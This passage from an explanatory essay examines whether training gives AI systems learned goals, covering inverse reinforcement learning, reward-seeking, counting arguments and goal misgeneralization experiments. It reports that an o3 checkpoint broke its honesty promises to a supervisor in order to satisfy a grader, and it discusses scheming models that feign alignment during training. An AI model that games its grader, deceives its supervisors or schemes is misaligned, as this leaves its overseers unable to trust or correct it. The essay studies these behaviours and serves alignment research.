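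For networks with no separate planning component, the evidence is less direct. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which such networks learned to predict the results of their actions or to plan routes through unfamiliar places. They also cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. But a model writing a burglar's dialogue may represent the burglar's goal without pursuing it anywhere else, so one also has to show that a represented goal consistently guides the system's choices. A policy may also have several goals at once, some intended and some not.

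*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises two general objections to looking for goals inside a system. Two systems can pursue the same outcome through different mechanisms, so a detector built for one may miss the other. Part of a goal may also lie in the environment. For example, a mouse searching for cheese may only register that it is looking for something yellow. Both objections are sound, but the paper's failed attempt to read tasks from raw weights is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the networks were simple linear ones trained on artificial data and the detector had no data from them while they were running.

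### Measurements on language models

How far do language models use what they can do to achieve a goal they are given? Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in this way, so that they don't mistake incompetence for lack of effort:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of capabilities − random result)

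In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is off by about 10%, so the model should measure several times. Everitt and colleagues separately tested skills such as measuring to estimate how well each model could do if it fully used its capabilities. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers of 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

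Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because the models took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies. It measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and a thermostat would probably get a perfect score by the same standard. The method cannot identify an unintended goal, because a model pursuing one would simply get a low score.

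Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and examined its internal representations. They gave the model a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance, whereas the warehouse robot would have failed the rotation test.

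When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

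They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about the map. Overall, though, the model's moves fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues could reduce this mismatch by letting the reconstruction contain several possible positions for the goal and the agent, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

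The causal evidence is weaker still. When the team altered the model's internal activity to shift the goal square, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The probe shows that the network contains information about the goal, but not that the model uses the map the probe reconstructed.

### Can one read a goal into anything?

All the behavioural tests face an old objection from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to work out a reward from behaviour that maximizes it. Different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one of these is always a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward all policies are equally good, so it fits the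 robot that drives east, the robot that finds its dock and a robot that never moves.

Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by preferring one under which the observed policy does clearly better than the alternatives. This excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, but it still assumes that the system is good at achieving its goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide a policy into a reward and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns the reward into actions, including any biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because one can always define a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward is.

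Their result allows at least three explanations of the warehouse robot's behavior. The robot might care about nothing and drive east regardless. It might value each eastward move and choose well. Or it might hate each eastward move and reliably choose what it hates most. All three predict the same movements in every building, so further observation won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these odd ones, because they are among the simplest available. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these contain hardly anything else. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an opposite explanation of nearly the same length. This part of the argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of language for measuring simplicity, and nobody has precisely defined "reasonable". They conclude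 that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that don't come from the behaviour.

Their paper is about inferring human preferences, and an engineer studying a trained system has more evidence. The engineer can read a chess program's search code and see that it picks the move with the highest evaluation. This rules out the interpretation that the program has the goal of losing but picks the moves that serve that goal worst. The planner inside a language model is much harder to find, so the objection is stronger there.

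Assumptions can also make the behaviour itself more informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward. But they offer a solution for problems with entropy regularization, in which the system benefits from keeping its choices random. Such a system still chooses better actions more often, so the frequencies of its choices carry information about how much better those actions are.

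### What a restricted set of goals rules out

In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem of whether, given a controller that works, there is any objective function for which it is the best possible controller.

Let *x* be a machine's distance from its target. Left alone, the distance grows at a rate equal to itself. The controller pushes with force *u*, so that

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

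The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is its gain. The distance then changes at the rate (1 − *k*)*x*, so any gain above 1 brings the machine to its target. The allowed costs have the form

cost = ∫ (*qx*² + *u*²) d*t*

where *q* is the importance of distance relative to effort. The lowest possible cost from a distance *x* is *px*² for some number *p*. Under the best control, the cost being paid at each moment exactly matches the fall in the cost still to come, so the smallest value of *qx*² + *u*² + 2*px*(*x* + *u*) over all choices of *u* must be zero. The minimum is at *u* = −*px*, which means that *k* = *p*, and substituting this gives

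*q* = *k*² − 2*k*

A gain of 3 gives *q* = 3, so the controller behaves as if distance mattered three times as much as effort. A gain of 1.5 also brings the machine to its target but gives *q* = −0.75, which would reward distance from the target. No cost of this kind with a non-negative *q* explains that controller. The totals for a machine that starts at a distance of 1 show why.

| Gain *k* | Total squared distance | Total squared effort | Implied *q* |
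|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

A gain of 2 results in less distance and less effort than a gain of 1.5, so nobody who wanted less of either would choose 1.5. A gain of 3 takes more effort than a gain of 2 but reduces the distance further, which is a sensible trade for someone who cares about distance.

The claim that a controller minimizes a cost of this kind is therefore testable, because it is false of some working controllers. If any cost is allowed, the claim no longer rules anything out. For example, the cost (*u* + 1.5*x*)² makes a gain of 1.5 perfect, but only because it rewards the controller for what it already does. Allowing any planner has the same effect, because the controller might then be aiming for *q* = 3 and doing it badly. An observer has to restrict both the possible goals and the possible mistakes, preferably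 before looking at the behaviour.

### A working definition

A *learned goal* can be defined as an outcome that a trained system steers towards across varied circumstances, but this definition fits almost anything without further conditions. The outcome must be a state of the world, not one of the system's own actions, and the observer must name it in advance. The circumstances must include some in which pursuing that outcome requires different behaviour from pursuing a rival outcome. The system must also reach the outcome by different routes when the usual one is blocked, and do so more reliably than it would if it only followed a simple reaction rule.

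A thermostat has no learned goal under this definition, because nobody trained it. The definition doesn't require consciousness or a represented goal, so people who hold the calibration view can use it without granting that a robot wants anything. Finding a represented goal that guides a system's choices would still strengthen the case that the system has a learned goal, and would help predict its behavior in untested circumstances.

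The engineers can test the warehouse robot by placing it in a bay that opens only to the west. If it backs out and goes around, it has a learned goal of reaching the east end. If it pushes against the bay's closed end until its battery dies, it was only following its compass.

Testing whether a language-model agent has learned a goal requires varying its instructions as well as its surroundings. A goal square named in a prompt is not a learned goal, because another prompt can name a different square. Following instructions is a better candidate. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A tendency to move toward a useless key would be another candidate if it persisted across many different prompts and the model went around obstacles to reach the key.

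## Does training form goals? The arguments and objections

Putting the warehouse robot in a bay that opens only to the west can show whether that robot has a learned goal. It can't show whether training tends to produce such goals. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Training selects policies by their results.
2. Many policies with different aims get the same results in training.
3. On long and varied tasks, policies that steer towards outcomes do well.
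4. So training tends to produce a policy that steers towards some outcome, which need not be the one people rewarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the first two steps. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) worked out the third. Critics have also focused on particular steps, and it is possible to reject one and keep the others.

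### What a reward does to a policy

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It keeps a score for each and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Both scores start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy picks A and earns a reward of 1. The simplest policy-gradient method then raises the score of the chosen action by

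step size × reward × (1 − its probability)

and lowers the other score by step size × reward × that action's probability. With a step size of 0.1, A's score rises by 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05. The probability of A becomes 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525. A second rewarded choice of A takes it to about 0.549, and after about fifty it is close to 0.9.

The reward appears in the update rule, but nothing in the policy, which consists of two numbers, represents it. If the engineers switched the reward off, the policy would go on picking A. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues on these grounds that people are wrong to treat reward as the goal they have given the system. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

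The warehouse robot shows how this can go wrong. At a junction it goes east or west. The score for west stays at zero, and the score for east is the sum of the weights of whichever internal signals are on. One signal comes on when the camera shows a dock to the east. The other comes on whenever the compass works. In the training aisles both are always on, so each time the robot goes east and earns its point, both weights rise by the same amount. Once each has reached 2, the robot goes east 98% of the time. In the new building there is no dock to the east, so the first signal is off, but the compass signal alone still sends the robot east 88% of the time. Training strengthened both "go to the dock" and "go east" without selecting between them.

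A third signal could be a prediction that going east will earn a point. If the network never computes this prediction, the signal stays off and its weight stays at zero. This is Turner's main reason for doubting that trained systems will mainly pursue reward. A robot that has earned rewards for putting away trash was probably processing information about trash at the time, so training strengthens its trash-related computations. But if the third signal is on, its weight rises along with the others, and the network starts to act partly on its prediction of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen.

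Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe AI as something people grow, compare training to natural selection, as do other writers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They also warn that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. Turner uses it to argue that selecting for reward need not produce a system that wants reward, just as selecting for reproduction did not produce people who want above all to reproduce. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they offer no theory that data could falsify. That is a fair complaint about an analogy, but the arithmetic above is enough to support the first step of the argument without one.

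### When reward becomes the goal

Turner's essay covers only methods like the one above, in which the policy doesn't plan with a model of the world. PlaNet, the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues discuss, chooses actions by predicting reward, so it pursues predicted reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

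Turner's essay also did not address language models. These models have usually been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so the third signal may be active from the start. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

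Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, behaves identically to a model that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

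The models came from different points in OpenAI's reinforcement learning run for o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More training had made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also used 14 coding evaluations to test preferences about trivial matters such as quotation marks. The models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, but their choices changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

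The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognize a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. The measure does not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Still, the result meets two conditions for a learned goal. The researchers named the outcome in advance, and they set up situations where pursuing it required different behaviour from pursuing its rival. They did not test whether the model would find another way to get approval if they blocked the usual one.

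### Many motives with the same score

The warehouse robot is the only example the second step of the argument needs. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris explain how general the problem is. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence in training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They call some of these patterns motivations only to predict what the AI does, and don't claim that the network contains a component that resembles a motive.

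A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can score equally well whether it seeks reward, has a distant goal or follows a collection of habits. An agent with a distant goal passes the tests so that its developers will deploy it, and it has a reason to acquire power once it can. An agent that follows a collection of habits may instead behave much as it did in training.

The motive the developers intended may even earn less reward than an unintended one. Suppose 5 of 100 tests contain mistakes. An agent that tries to write correct code passes 95, and an agent that tries to pass tests passes all 100. The second agent therefore gets more reward, even though the developers wanted the first.

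But the goals a model ends up with depend on its starting point as well as on reward. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish reinforcement learning without cheating in ways that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. In May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* added the larger reservation that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, and that this effect might turn out to be the dominant influence.

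### Does counting goals tell us anything?

Some arguments infer that training is likely to produce the wrong goal because many different goals would lead an AI to perform well in training. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that an AI would steer towards something other than what it was trained to steer towards because "there are many ways to perform well in training." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. On this argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate an AI to behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later, whereas an honest AI needs one of a few specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems likelier to produce a schemer.

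Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. It trains on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right may give any answer to the rest, so nearly all such functions are useless at addition, yet the trained network gets new sums right.

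Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had parameters close to those of networks that did well on new examples, but ordinary training still found a network that did well. So counting the functions that fit the training examples doesn't predict which one training will find.

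The count also depends on what one counts, because "a random goal" is no better defined than "a random chord" of a circle. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the edge, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the chord at right angles through it, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle.

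In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth argued that one can correct the count by counting settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so the corrected count rightly predicts that networks will learn addition, which a count of functions does not. It may still favour the wrong goal, because the simplest goal that fits need not be the intended one. For instance, "go east" is arguably simpler than "go to the dock".

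Another reply in the same discussion found a flaw in the comparison with addition. A network that has only memorized its 992 sums fails on new ones, so its developers notice. A capable schemer would pass both new and old tests, because passing them serves its goal. Networks' usual success on new examples is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against memorizing.

Belrose and Pope have a separate argument that training disfavours schemers. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. Scheming also seems to need long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into networks that are effectively shallow. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

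Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which one training will produce. But the failure of the opposing argument is not nearly enough to support their figure of 0.1%. The second step also still holds, because it is only the claim that the training results don't determine the goal. In the example of the three-parameter temperature sensor, the readings at 0 and 100 degrees left the third parameter at its starting value. Counting that parameter's possible values wouldn't have shown which one the sensor had, but it would have been a mistake to assume the value was zero.

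### Do long and varied tasks favour goals?

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system has been optimized to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. An optimizer produced by training is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. The programmers don't specify its objective, which emerges because it led to good performance in training.

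Why would training produce a learned optimizer? For noughts and crosses it has no reason to, since a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety changes this, and offer a small model. They measure selection in bits, one for each time a process halves the range of possibilities. Training has *P* bits to spend and *N* kinds of task, each requiring a completely different policy. It can tune habits for every kind, or spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that supplies *x* bits on any task. Each kind of task then gets

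(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

To take invented numbers, let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². The best choice of *x* is then half of *N*.

| Kinds of task | Bits from search | Bits from tuned habits | Total per task | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search is hardly worth building for two kinds of task, but with sixty the system relies on it almost entirely. The weak point is the assumption that the tasks have nothing in common, because real networks reuse habits from one task in another. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and mention pressures that favour habits instead. Developers spend far more computation on training a model than on each run of it, and they may penalise slow answers. The ability to save intermediate results favours search, and this has become more important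 since 2019 because modern language models can write out their reasoning before they answer.

*Physics of RL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind gets stronger only when that kind comes up, but "work out what the grader is checking" can get stronger on all of them. In the post's simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out rare. This assumes that thinking about the grader gives some advantage on average, and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The result fits the trend in o3, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether either assumption holds.

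One objection to the third step is that people needn't train systems on such a wide range of tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argues that society could get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services with bounded jobs instead of one general agent. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this might make learned optimizers less likely, and that many such services might together match a general system. The third step would still be true, but developers could avoid its consequences by training each system more narrowly. They may not do so, however. Højmark and colleagues observe that leading laboratories are massively scaling up reinforcement learning, and any laboratory that trains one model on many kinds of task is creating the conditions under which, according to the argument, goals form.

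Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the third step but dispute how much it matters. Their prediction that agents trained by long reinforcement learning will be ineffective in the open-ended world looks weaker now, because the late version of o3 was a capable coding model and also the version that most readily broke its promises to satisfy the grader. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to test systems in low-stakes settings first, but this helps only if the tests reveal the goal, and a model that does whatever it thinks a grader rewards will tend to do well on tests.

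Belrose and Pope also dispute the inference from search to goals. They imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. If the system considers enough plans, it will find one that exploits a quirk of the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It won't start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. The system has an internal objective and searches extensively, but it doesn't flexibly pursue the goal of reducing lawsuits.

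The example is convincing, and Hubinger and colleagues had already written that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. But a learned goal doesn't require internal search. Belrose and Pope themselves favour the view that talk of goals is just a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On that view, a robot that keeps finding new ways to the east wall has the goal of reaching it. They add that an AI's goals are easy to predict because they will resemble the ones its training data illustrate, but the robot's training data illustrated two goals.

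### Characters learned from text

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network that has already learned to continue almost any text, including text by and about people with goals. Proponents of both the calibration view and the goal-formation view tend to picture training as starting from nothing, as it does for the warehouse robot. This difference has led to a third position, that a chatbot's goals belong to a character the model plays. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a pretrained model is better understood as a simulator of characters than as a character itself. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan has similarly described a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play.

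*The persona selection model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the fullest statement of this position. It holds that pretraining teaches a model a wide range of personas, meaning characters with typical values and manners, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems in stories. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Personas that would have given the rewarded answer become more probable, and the others less probable.

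This works like Bayes' rule. Suppose that a pretrained model treats the Assistant as 90% likely to be conscientious and 10% likely to be malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security hole into code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Developers then train the model on an example in which the Assistant inserts a hole that nobody asked for. The probability that it is malicious becomes

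(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

If the user had asked for insecure code as a demonstration, both characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probability would have stayed at 10%. The account therefore predicts that training on the same code can have very different effects depending on the request before it. It also predicts that training on a narrow fault can change behavior far outside coding, as happens in emergent misalignment.

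The persona account agrees with the calibration view that later training creates little from scratch. *The persona selection model* cites research in which fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the model after its later training. But the account is closer to the goal-formation view in holding that developers choose and adjust an existing character. A character has aims that affect what it does in situations training never covered, and developers can select the wrong character by accident.

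The persona account differs from both views on where unintended goals come from. The four-step argument implies that an unintended goal should be something that was correlated with reward in training, whereas the persona account allows the goal to come directly from text the model learned from. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal that it should not reveal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Very probably, no part of its training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably got the goal from that writing.

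Anthropic's post leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is an alien agent that wears the character as a mask. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, if developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch personalities whenever the user seems bored. The whole system would then steer towards engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

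One experiment in the post counts against the simplest form of the operating-system picture. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and had the model finish the user's sentence with the result of the toss. In one example, it gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The underlying pretrained model typically gave each result about an even chance. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. That could mean the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the character's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

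The persona account also has limits, as its own statement acknowledges. Networks that learn chess and Go from scratch become very good at winning without human text or any characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. If developers keep adding more of it, the characters may matter less. Anthropic's researchers did not get the impression that this happened during 2025, when the later stages of training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement. The AI 2027 scenario, quoted in a reply to the post, predicts that training on long tasks will gradually distort a helpful and honest character until it is unrecognizable.

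The o3 results look more like the AI 2027 prediction, since the model became more attentive to the grader as reinforcement learning went on. A defender of the persona account could answer that training had selected a different character, an ambitious exam candidate. That may be true, but if any behaviour can count as some character's, the account no longer rules anything out. Anthropic's researchers list as open questions what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning their model excludes.

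## Goal misgeneralization in experiments

The warehouse robot that drives east is hypothetical, but researchers have trained agents that fail in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations, using simple video games. The agents were neural networks that saw only the pixels on the screen. They normally trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a route. In most of the games, the researchers kept one feature of the levels the same throughout training and changed it for the test. They rewarded the agents only for doing the intended task.

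### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

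Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the real coin slightly more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

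The failure was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level.

A second game puts a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within larger and larger regions around the corner. These agents did better when the cheese was elsewhere, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, at which point location was a poor guide even in training.

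In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location. When the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" had earned the same reward in training, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on what the agent was meant to do. Langosco and colleagues call it a misgeneralized goal only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

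In keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. The 2025 paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a related problem in the reward itself. In its main example, a reward that gives even slight credit for reaching an intermediate state can make it optimal to stay there and never go on to the real goal. The keys agent made a similar mistake, although its reward gave no credit for keys.

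### A correct training objective can still fail

Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task if people can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if one can view the model, without further tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. In their examples, the model's behaviour in training was consistent with both goals. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or want anything.

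The first condition excludes incompetence, such as a robot that ends up at the wrong wall because the new warehouse is too dark for its camera. Shah and colleagues admit that "capable" is hard to define for a neural network and call their definition provisional.

Langosco and colleagues have a narrower definition for reinforcement learning. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and "agent" is more probable than "device" under the calculation by Orseau and colleagues. They checked this on paths they had constructed. A path to the goal's old location was 99.99% likely to be an agent's, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route was about 7% likely to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low" reward.

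In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its recent rewards. Nobody had designed it to fail this way or rewarded it for following, but its training did include a separate task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

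When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which earns a score of about zero in this game. The agent that skilfully followed the bad partner got a large negative score.

Their language-model example uses Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. All ten had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples were equally consistent with asking at least one question before answering. The ten examples were all correct, and they served in place of training data, since the experiment did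 not change Gopher's weights.

### The case for a badly tuned instrument

Image classifiers make similar mistakes. One team trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It learned to label any picture with snow in it as a wolf. A classifier for skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. A classifier for chest X-rays was more likely to report pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues say one can interpret these classifiers as having misgeneralized goals, such as "detect snow".

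Someone who holds the calibration view can conclude instead that the agents have no more of a goal than the classifiers do. The wolf classifier relies on snow because its training pictures showed wolves in snow, and the CoinRun agent relied on the end of the level because the coin was always there. Both errors can be corrected by adding the missing cases to training, which are wolves without snow and coins in the middle of the level. EASA's grid of conditions would have exposed the gap in the coin data if the engineers had included the coin's position as a condition. The 2% result also fits this view, since one extra reference point would likewise have corrected the three-parameter temperature sensor.

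The calibration reading explains well why the failures arise, but it explains less of what the agents do next. A classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf gives one wrong label, whereas the mouse makes dozens of moves that together take it to the wrong place.

### Competence in unfamiliar mazes

CoinRun is weak evidence of a learned goal, because "keep moving right and get past whatever is in the way" is close to a simple reaction rule. The maze is better evidence, because the route to the top-right corner often leads down or left for a while, and a mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in a dead end. The trained mouse found its way through mazes it had never seen. But this doesn't show whether the network looks ahead along a path or has just learned which turns tend to lead to that corner.

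Langosco and colleagues also examined what the CoinRun agent's value estimates respond to. The network has two outputs, an actor that picks moves and a critic that predicts future reward. Training uses these predictions to evaluate the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. This suggests that the agent was just heading right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still uses this agent as its example of goal misgeneralization, instead describes it as heading for the coin's original location.

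The critic's estimates therefore don't show what the actor steers towards, and the finished agent doesn't use them to choose its moves. The disagreement is a problem for the simplest form of the goal-formation view, in which training gives a system one aim, because the actor and the critic favour different places despite sharing most of a network.

### Editing the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a mouse trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither getting the cheese nor reaching the corner describes its behavior well alone.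 A simple statistical model predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, which looks more like a response to seeing cheese nearby than like planning a route.

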